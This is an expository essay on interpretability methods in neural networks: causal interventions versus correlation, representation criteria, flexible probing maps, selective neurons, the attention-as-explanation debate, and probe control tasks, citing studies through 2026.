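# Correlation and Causation in Interpreting Neural Networks, and How Flexible the Mapping to Human Concepts May Be

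## What it takes to explain a behaviour by a component

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the workings of its parts. A network computes its outputs through a long series of arithmetic operations, using constants called weights that are set by training on examples rather than by hand. Reading the weights one by one reveals little about why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore look for a part whose activity correlates with something a person can name, such as the grammatical number of a subject or the harmfulness of a request, and offer that part as the explanation. This practice is disputed on two grounds. The first is causation, since a part's activity can correlate with a behaviour without contributing to it. The second is the mapping from the network's numbers to human concepts, since a flexible enough mapping lets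 researchers find any concept in any network.

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of numbers and turns it into a new list. The numbers are *activations*, and each place in the list is a neuron, or unit. For a given input, a layer of 1,000 neurons produces a vector of 1,000 activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives how far the point lies along the direction. Several directions together span a subspace. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's.

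A *component* is a part of the network that someone offers as an explanation of a behaviour. Early work on image classifiers favoured single neurons, and seemed to find some that represented red or vertical edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the later interest in directions to evidence that one neuron can respond to several unrelated properties.

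Claiming that a component detects negation, for example, involves both picking out a part of the network and giving that part a meaning. Williams and colleagues distinguish the two using philosophers' terms, *vehicle* for the part and *content* for what it stands for. They also expect a mechanistic explanation to show that the part plays a well-defined causal role in producing the behaviour, because even an exact regularity only describes the behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take a similar view of computational explanation in general. On their view, explaining an outcome means finding what made a difference to it, and so being able to say what would have happened if things had been different.

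Researchers answer such questions with an *intervention*. They set an activation to a chosen value in the middle of a run and let the rest of the network compute as usual. The activation then no longer depends on anything upstream, so any change in the output comes from the new value.

### Two units with the same record

Take a network whose input x is either +1 or −1. Two hidden units copy the input, so a = x and b = x, and the output is y = 2a + 0b. In ordinary runs both units correlate perfectly with the output, and anyone who knows b can predict y without error. Interventions give a different picture:

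| Run | Output when x = +1 | Output when x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2 | −2 |
| Flip the sign of b | +2 | −2 |
| Flip the sign of a | −2 | +2 |
| Set b to 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher can record a, b and y but cannot see the weights, and knows only that the output has the form αa + βb. In every ordinary run a equals b, so the output is (α + β)x, and the recordings show only that α + β = 2. The weights could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3, for example. More ordinary runs would not help, because a equals b in those too. If the researcher instead intervenes by keeping x at +1 and setting b to −1, the output is α − β. This output is 2, so α must be 2 and β must be 0. In statistical terms, the recordings alone do not *identify* the two weights, because several pairs of weights fit them equally well, but adding the intervention leaves only one pair that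 fits.

Confounding misleads the researcher here. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, defines it as the presence of unobserved causes of two or more variables. The input x influences both b and, through a, y, so b and y vary together even though neither influences the other.

When analysts can observe a common cause, they usually hold it constant and check whether the correlation remains. This does not work inside a network, because when x is held at +1, b is always +1, and no ordinary run can show b changing while x stays the same. The same is true of a large network that computes without randomness, since the full input determines every activation. A researcher can hold some properties of the input constant, such as its topic, but a property nobody thought of may still be a confounder.

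With two units, one could also read the weights and notice the zero. In a real network, many layers of non-linear arithmetic may lie between a component and the output, so no single weight shows whether the component affects the output. Intervening is still easy, however. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can observe and alter artificial networks about as freely as computing power allows, whereas neuroscientists have no such access to the brain.

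### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts questions into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder. *Association* concerns what you can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as a disease from a symptom. It is expressed as an ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x). *Intervention* concerns what happens if someone acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure my headache. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone set x from outside. *Counterfactuals* concern a particular past case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

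No amount of information from a lower rung is enough to answer a question on a higher one. In the two-unit network, with both inputs equally common, the probability that y is +2 is 1 when b is observed to be +1, but one half when someone sets b to +1.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability in *Position*. Their running example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

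| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | A classifier can decode refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations bring about refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
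| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, which change of activations would have caused refusal? | In this run, that change would have done it | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

The gap on the first rung is between a and b. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations under study and the refusal, and the classifier would be just as accurate.

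Intervention, the second rung, can also mislead. If the toy network instead outputs the sign of a + b, setting either unit to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero does. Either unit is sufficient for the output, so neither is necessary. A component can therefore contribute to a behaviour even if removing it has no effect, and an intervention that does have an effect doesn't rule out other routes to the same behaviour. Summary statistics can also hide an effect. Flipping a in the original network reverses every output, but over many runs +2 and −2 still each occur half the time. A researcher who compared only these overall frequencies would wrongly conclude that a does nothing.

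It is less clear how far out of reach the third rung is. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable at present. They give the example of asking what a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have written if its layer 5 activations had been those it computes for the Colosseum. In their view, answering this takes a structural model of what else to hold fixed, which swapping the activations does not provide. This difficulty is severe for people, since nobody can treat a patient and then rerun the same afternoon without the drug. But a network without randomness can repeat a run exactly with one activation changed, and that seems to be all we need to answer a counterfactual question purely about activations. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when the result of such an intervention matches the counterfactual answer. The difficulty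 returns in full when the question is about a concept. To answer "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", someone must first decide which activations amount to recognising harm.

Published claims are often worded more strongly than their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half allow a stronger reading than the method supports. For example, a paper may report an intervention and then refer to "the" circuit, which implies there is only one. The count depends on how the annotators ranked verbs such as "encodes", so it measures loose wording more than false results. In a smaller audit, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found that none of ten prominent papers had a section on the assumptions needed for its causal claims to follow.

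### When a component represents a property

Many explanations go further than "this part matters" and hold that the part *represents* something. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has spelled out what that would take. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions on a pattern of activations and a property of the input:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
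- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and stops short of calling them necessary and sufficient.

Correlation can meet only the first condition. According to Harding, activations carry information about a property if a probe, a classifier that takes activations as input, can predict the property on inputs outside its training data. Units a and b both pass this test for the sign of x.

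To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher has to reduce that information, leave the rest of the activation vector as it was, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Unit b fails this test. An example from one of Harding's referees shows why the way the output gets worse matters. A model continues "the man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If the researcher removes the information about singular and plural and the split becomes 50–50, the model was using that information. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its performance may have suffered, but the intervention has disturbed something other than number. This is always a risk because one activation vector carries information about many properties at once. Harding accepts that experimenters can check only a finite list of these properties,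 and treats the clean intervention as an ideal that real experiments approximate to varying degrees.

The last condition is for explaining failures. Suppose the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher proposes that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. This differs from a case where the activations carry no information about parts of speech. To test the proposal, the researcher changes the activations to indicate a noun, again leaving the rest alone, and checks whether BERT now rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical. Unit a would pass this kind of test. If a fault made it −1 while x was +1, the network would produce the output for the other input, and correcting a would restore the right output.

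### Reading anything off a lookup table

So far, we have taken two units as given and asked which of them matters. Usually, the researcher must first find the component by fitting a map from activation vectors to a concept, and a map that is too flexible can compute the concept itself even if the network does not.

Suppose a network produces the activation vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for four inputs, and a coin toss assigns each input a label of 0 or 1. If the map from activations to labels may be any function, it can be a lookup table that lists each vector with its label, which reproduces the coin tosses perfectly. A lookup table can fit any of the 16 possible labellings, and the only property of the network it relies on is that the four vectors differ.

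A map that must separate the 0s from the 1s with a straight line can reproduce only 14 of the 16 labellings. It fails on the two in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners don't. But if each input has three activations instead of two, and the four points don't all lie in one plane, a plane can separate the 0s from the 1s in all 16. How much a restriction to linear maps rules out therefore depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, and language models have thousands of dimensions.

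The lookup table needs only that different inputs give different vectors, a property called *injectivity*, which language models have. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers with randomly drawn starting weights, two different prompts have zero probability of producing identical activations at the last word position. Collisions occur only at exceptional settings of the weights, for instance when two words have exactly the same input vector, and ordinary training does not lead to such settings. The paper also reports about 5 billion pairwise comparisons among 100,000 prompts, with no collision in any model or layer tested. The theorem holds both before and after training, so a lookup table works equally well on an untrained network.

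Testing the map on new inputs rules out a bare lookup table, because coin tosses recorded for four inputs do not predict the toss for a fifth. Harding's test for information already requires success on unseen inputs. But a sufficiently powerful map could pass by doing the computation itself. Nikolaou and colleagues also built a procedure that reconstructs the prompt from the activations at a single layer, and on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it recovered every word of its test prompts. Such a map could likewise recover the text and then compute whether its number of letters is prime. It would be right about new sentences too, but this would not show that the language model counts letters.

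Philosophers of computation faced a version of this problem long before today's networks existed. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, a physical system implements far too many computations. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax mappings can likewise allow too many claims about what a network represents. Interventions do not solve this problem when the map determines what to intervene on. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions that include injectivity, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, even when the match must hold under interventions.

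Researchers who explain a network's behaviour by its components therefore have to establish whether the behaviour depends on those components, and whether the structure they report was already in the network or came from their mapping to human concepts.

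## Neurons and attention weights that track a behaviour

The quickest way to give a neuron a meaning is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. If the top ten images all show dogs, the researcher labels it a dog neuron. A more systematic method is to measure *unit selectivity*, which is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class of inputs than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used an index adapted from neuroscience:

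selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its mean activation on all other classes. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, a unit that averages 0.9 on 7s and 0.1 on the other digits has a selectivity of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. The index ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average on every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class.

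A unit can have a high selectivity score and carry little information. A unit that outputs 1 for 7s and 0 for every other digit has a perfect score but carries less than half a bit, because nine times out of ten its output only rules out 7. A unit that outputs 1 for five of the ten digits and 0 for the other five has a selectivity of only 0.38, but it carries one bit because its output halves the possibilities. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, repeated their tests with a measure of information, and got similar results.

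### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit comes from a language model that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. The model read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, kept a running state of 4,096 units, and learned only to predict the next byte. When they fitted a linear classifier to the final state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, they noticed one unit that seemed to track sentiment by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a simple threshold on this unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They took the small difference to suggest that almost all the model's information about sentiment was in that one unit.

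But the difference would also be small if the other units duplicated the information. One can check by leaving out the sentiment neuron, as Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) did in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. The table gives their classifiers' accuracy on IMDB and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Units given to the classifier | SST | IMDB |
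|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The model therefore holds plenty of information about sentiment outside that neuron.

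They described this as ablation, but they removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and left the language model unchanged. The result shows where a classifier can find sentiment, but not what the model uses when it writes. Radford and colleagues have better evidence on that question. When they held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated reviews, the reviews were positive or negative respectively, although some of the negative ones contained a positive sentence. So the unit can influence the sentiment of the text, but this doesn't establish whether the model needs it.

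"Sentiment" may also be too generous a label. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each SST sentence, the accuracy of the classifier using all 4,096 units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The latest words apparently influence the final state too much, which ordinary reviews rarely reveal. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in later language models a single direction, rather than a single neuron, captures most of sentiment, and supports this with interventions.

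### Selective units and the damage from removing them

How strongly a unit activates can be a poor guide to how much the output depends on it. In a different sentiment classifier, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found a correlation of only 0.19 between the units' activations and the effects of ablating them. Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's selectivity is a guide to how much the network depends on it. They studied three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network for small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They set one unit at a time to zero, with the others intact, and compared the resulting drop in performance on test images with the unit's selectivity.

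Morcos and colleagues removed units to test whether the more selective ones mattered more to the network. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was just 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. The researchers warned that methods based on highly selective units may mislead, though they had tested selectivity for whole classes and not for features such as edges or textures.

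Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objecting to measuring the damage from ablation over all classes at once. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of places, they ablated a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. A loss of 23 percentage points in one class of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity predicts overall damage badly, but found that it predicts the damage to a unit's worst-hit class quite well. The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage by chance, but the classes that suffered were mostly ones that made sense given what the unit responded to.

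Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) raised two further problems in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. First, redundancy can hide the contribution of a unit removed on its own, so they removed units cumulatively, in order of selectivity. Second, selectivity tends to rise from layer to layer, while Morcos and colleagues had found that ablations do more harm in early layers. Pooling the layers can then make selective units look unimportant even if selectivity and importance go together within every layer, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues found this pattern in small networks with the common ReLU activation function. Morcos and colleagues had also checked each layer separately and seen no relationship in the later ones, but they removed only one unit at a time, so redundancy could have hidden it.

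Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because it removes a unit from a network that learned with it in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. Training minimises a measure of error, and they added a term that penalised or rewarded the average selectivity of the units. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With selectivity cut to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Even a small reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and the strongest reward lowered it to about 25%.

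The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. But they were always more selective than the single units, and the penalty barely affected them in the last two convolutional layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks can do without selective single units, but weaker evidence that they can do without selective directions. It also doesn't show that the selective units in an ordinary network do nothing. Training with a penalty produces a different network, so the bed unit may still matter a lot in the network that has it. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training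 data.

### One BERT neuron, three labels

These tests assumed that we know what a unit responds to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how easily that assumption can be wrong. They collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221, in BERT's last layer, in each of several datasets. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were historical statements that opened with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own suggests a clear label for the neuron, but the labels are unrelated.

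To see how common this was, they asked annotators to look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and some were random draws. The annotators did not know whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the random draws. Across four datasets, a neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns.

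Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's representations, which places similar sentences close together and sentences from different datasets in different regions. Along any direction, the furthest sentences within one dataset are likely to be neighbours, and so to share a topic or a style. In another dataset, the furthest sentences are a different group of neighbours. The annotators also contributed, with one reporting 40 patterns in 25 directions and another reporting 23 in 40.

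Some labels do reflect consistent patterns. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in about a quarter of the cases checked. It did so across all four datasets in only 1.9% of cases, still far more than chance would produce. A label based on top examples is therefore a guess about one end of a neuron's range on one dataset, and needs checking on other data.

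The result for random directions is more damaging, because if top sentences look just as meaningful for an arbitrary direction, then finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network's computation. The annotator is much like the overly flexible maps discussed earlier, since someone who sees ten sentences first can then choose whichever feature fits, such as topic, grammar, length or punctuation.

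One remedy is to draw examples from more varied text and allow only a narrow kind of label. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for neurons that promote one specific next word, using a corpus built from many smaller datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

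Attention seemed to offer an explanation that needed no labelling. These text classifiers turn each word into a vector, compute a positive *attention weight* for each word, with the weights summing to 1, and base the prediction on the weighted average of the vectors. The network computes attention weights anew for each input, so despite their name they are activations, not trained constants. Many researchers displayed them as a heat map over the text and interpreted the brightest words as the reasons for the prediction.

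Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading in three steps, mostly on networks that read a text in both directions before attending to it:

- They compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes without the word. The agreement was weak. On IMDB reviews, the rank correlation with a measure based on gradients (how sensitive the prediction is to each word) averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean the same ranking.
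- They shuffled the attention weights among the words and left everything else alone. Often the prediction hardly moved.
- For each input, they searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that would keep the prediction within 0.01. They found very different ones for a large share of inputs.

In one negative film review, the network put most of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. There were exceptions, such as detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where shifting attention in the positive cases did change the output, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

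A small example shows why such alternatives are easy to find. Suppose a review has three words, and the network scores their vectors −6, −4 and −5, where negative scores count towards a negative review. The average is −5 whether attention is split equally between the first two words or placed entirely on the third, so two heat maps that highlight completely different words give the same prediction. An average IMDB review has 179 words. Because the attention weights must sum to 1, 178 of them can be adjusted, and only the average score has to stay the same. The network has also already processed the whole text, so the vector for "was" may contain much of the information it took from "waste".

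Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every input, without using the part of the network that computes attention, and nobody had shown that any actual model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation needn't be the only one, so finding alternative weights does not refute an explanation based on the original ones.

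They then fixed the attention weights to be equal for all words. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so attention mattered little there, and they dropped both. They also retrained the ordinary model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. On the diabetes task it already varied widely for negative cases, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.

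In their main experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole alternative models. Each had to match the original model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as far from the original's as possible, with one set of trained parameters for all inputs. This was harder than choosing weights input by input, but it could still succeed. One such model for IMDB scored 0.905 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter granted that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but argued that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerates how easy it is.

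Their best evidence in favour of attention came from passing the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table gives that model's F1 scores.

| Attention weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the ordinary model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

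Except on anaemia, the original weights were much more useful than the alternatives, so they evidently carry information about which words matter. In Harding's terms, though, this establishes information but not use, because the weights were tested in a different model from the one that produced them.

This exchange involves the disputes over both causation and flexible mappings. Jain and Wallace intervened on the attention weights, so their results bear on whether those weights affect the prediction. But what the results mean depends on which replacement weights a researcher may choose. If the researcher can choose freely for every input, finding an alternative is about as surprising as finding a lookup table that fits a series of coin tosses. This freedom makes a result uninformative whether it is used to reject an explanation, as it is here, or to support one. Requiring one model to produce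 all the attention weights limits that freedom, much like requiring a straight line in place of a lookup table.

The drawback of this constraint is that an alternative model has different parameters. Its existence shows that good predictions do not determine where a model attends, but it does not show what the original model relied on. Leavitt and Morcos's retrained networks have the same limitation. Shuffling the attention weights is crude, but it tests the network whose behaviour we wanted to explain.

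*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using saliency methods rather than attention weights to find out how much each input word contributed to a model's output, because saliency methods are designed to measure this.

### Neurons and attention weights in recent work

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the exchange over attention as a historical episode that followed the arrival of transformers and BERT. The classifiers of 2019 had one layer of attention, whereas even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads across 12 layers, so there is no longer a single heat map to interpret.

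Researchers still look at attention weights, but usually with a warning or a further test. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where failure was most likely, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. These figures are averages over heads, so a difference in a few heads could have gone unnoticed. The paper treats attention weights as a signal of where information is routed, not as direct evidence that the model used it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, and tests this by deleting the most attended sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based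 Intervention* (2026) sets a stricter test for models that generate text, in which researchers shift the attention, confirm that it moved, and then check whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

The evidence that single neurons affect behaviour is stronger than the disputes of 2018 might have suggested, though it comes mostly from silencing them in groups. In a model that processes sound, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silenced 26 neurons that respond to both classical music and jazz. This impaired the recognition of music genres, while silencing randomly chosen neurons did not. In language models, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that zeroing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced a measure of emotion, and that zeroing up to 128 added little. That measure was the position of the model's own activations along an "emotion direction", so this test doesn't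 show how much the text changed.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, go furthest in defending neurons as units of analysis. They estimate each neuron's effect on the output and keep the neurons with the largest effects, regardless of which examples activate them most. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also found that explanations using neurons need no more parts than those using sparse autoencoders, which learn new directions to replace neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) likewise searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

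## Probes and how powerful they should be

A search for single selective neurons can miss information that is spread across a whole layer, as much of the sentiment information was in the review model. Researchers look for such information by training a probe on the whole activation vector. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run labelled examples through it and record the activation vectors at a chosen layer.
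3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from those vectors alone.
4. Test the classifier on examples it did not train on.

Parts of speech are the usual test case. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love jazz". If a probe labels both correctly from the vector for "love" alone, that vector must carry information about the surrounding words.

A linear probe multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix A, adds a constant b for each label, and picks the label with the highest score in Ah + b. A multilayer probe first passes h through one or more hidden layers of its own, so it can combine activations in non-linear ways.

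A probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, therefore asks what an accuracy of, say, 87.8% should be compared with. An obvious baseline is the same probe's accuracy on an untrained network.

### Untrained networks also score well

Zhang and Bowman (2018) made that comparison in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, using recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. Some had learned to translate English into German, some to predict the next word, and one still had its random starting weights. They trained a probe with one hidden layer on each network to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word in newspaper text should have. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the first layer of a language model and of the untrained network. The last column is a baseline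 that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag.

| Share of the probe's training data | Trained language model | Untrained network | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

With all the training data, the untrained network was only three points behind. On a harder task, with 1,327 tags for how a word combines with its neighbours, the untrained network scored 85.4%, the language model 93.0% and the baseline 71.6%. So random weights gave nearly two thirds of the improvement over the baseline that one might have credited to training.

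Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network scrambles its input without losing much of it, so a probe with enough examples can recover the neighbouring words and memorise which combinations go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to name the neighbouring words from a single activation vector, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from preserving the neighbours better. That advantage is clearest in the bottom row of the table, where the probe has too few examples to memorise combinations.

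### Control tasks and the case for weak probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring directly how much a probe can memorise. A *control task* uses the same text and the same set of tags as the real task, but assigns the tags at random. For each word in the vocabulary, the researcher draws one tag, with common tags more likely, and gives it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might become an adjective and "ran" a preposition wherever they appear. No network could have picked up these tags from its training, so the probe has to learn them word by word. For words that appear only in the test data, it can do no better than chance. Hewitt and Liang then defined

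probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This has nothing to do with the unit selectivity of neurons. A selective probe does well on real tags and badly on random ones. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, in percentages and percentage points. (Small discrepancies in the last column come from rounding.)

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Probe selectivity |
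|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The large multilayer probes learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Most of their capacity was also unnecessary. Shrinking one hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and about 12 points on the control task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help. With dropout, the selectivity of the probe with two large hidden layers fell to 3.4.

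Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe guess the part of speech even if the network hasn't represented it. They also tried a layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on this random layer and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so judging by accuracy alone, training would seem to have achieved nothing. But the probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the random layer and 8.8 on the trained one.

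In their example of how a powerful probe might mislead, the multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. Perhaps it found separate signs of a plural and a proper noun and combined them itself. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

Weak probes may miss information, however. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that some information about sentence structure is in a form the simple probe can't extract, and accepted that a researcher might choose the probe with a hidden layer for that reason. But that probe scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%.

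### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the best probe they can get, however complex. They started from what probing is supposed to measure, which they took to be the *mutual information* between the tags T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits it takes to state a word's tag to someone who knows nothing about the word. H(T | R) is the number it takes if that person already has the activations. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities p of the tags. But a probe supplies its own probabilities q, and its average loss (the mean of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct tag) satisfies

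loss(q) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and is never negative. Therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss(q)

For BERT and English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, apart from sampling error. If a weaker probe had a loss of 0.50, the estimate would be 3.11 bits. On this view, the weaker probe gives a worse estimate of the same quantity rather than a purer measurement.

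The same framework also undermines the quantity. Let S be a sentence and f(S) the activations that the network computes from it. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on S can add information about T that S did not already contain. If different sentences always give different activations, then f has an inverse, f⁻¹, which recovers the sentence, and we get

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T; S)

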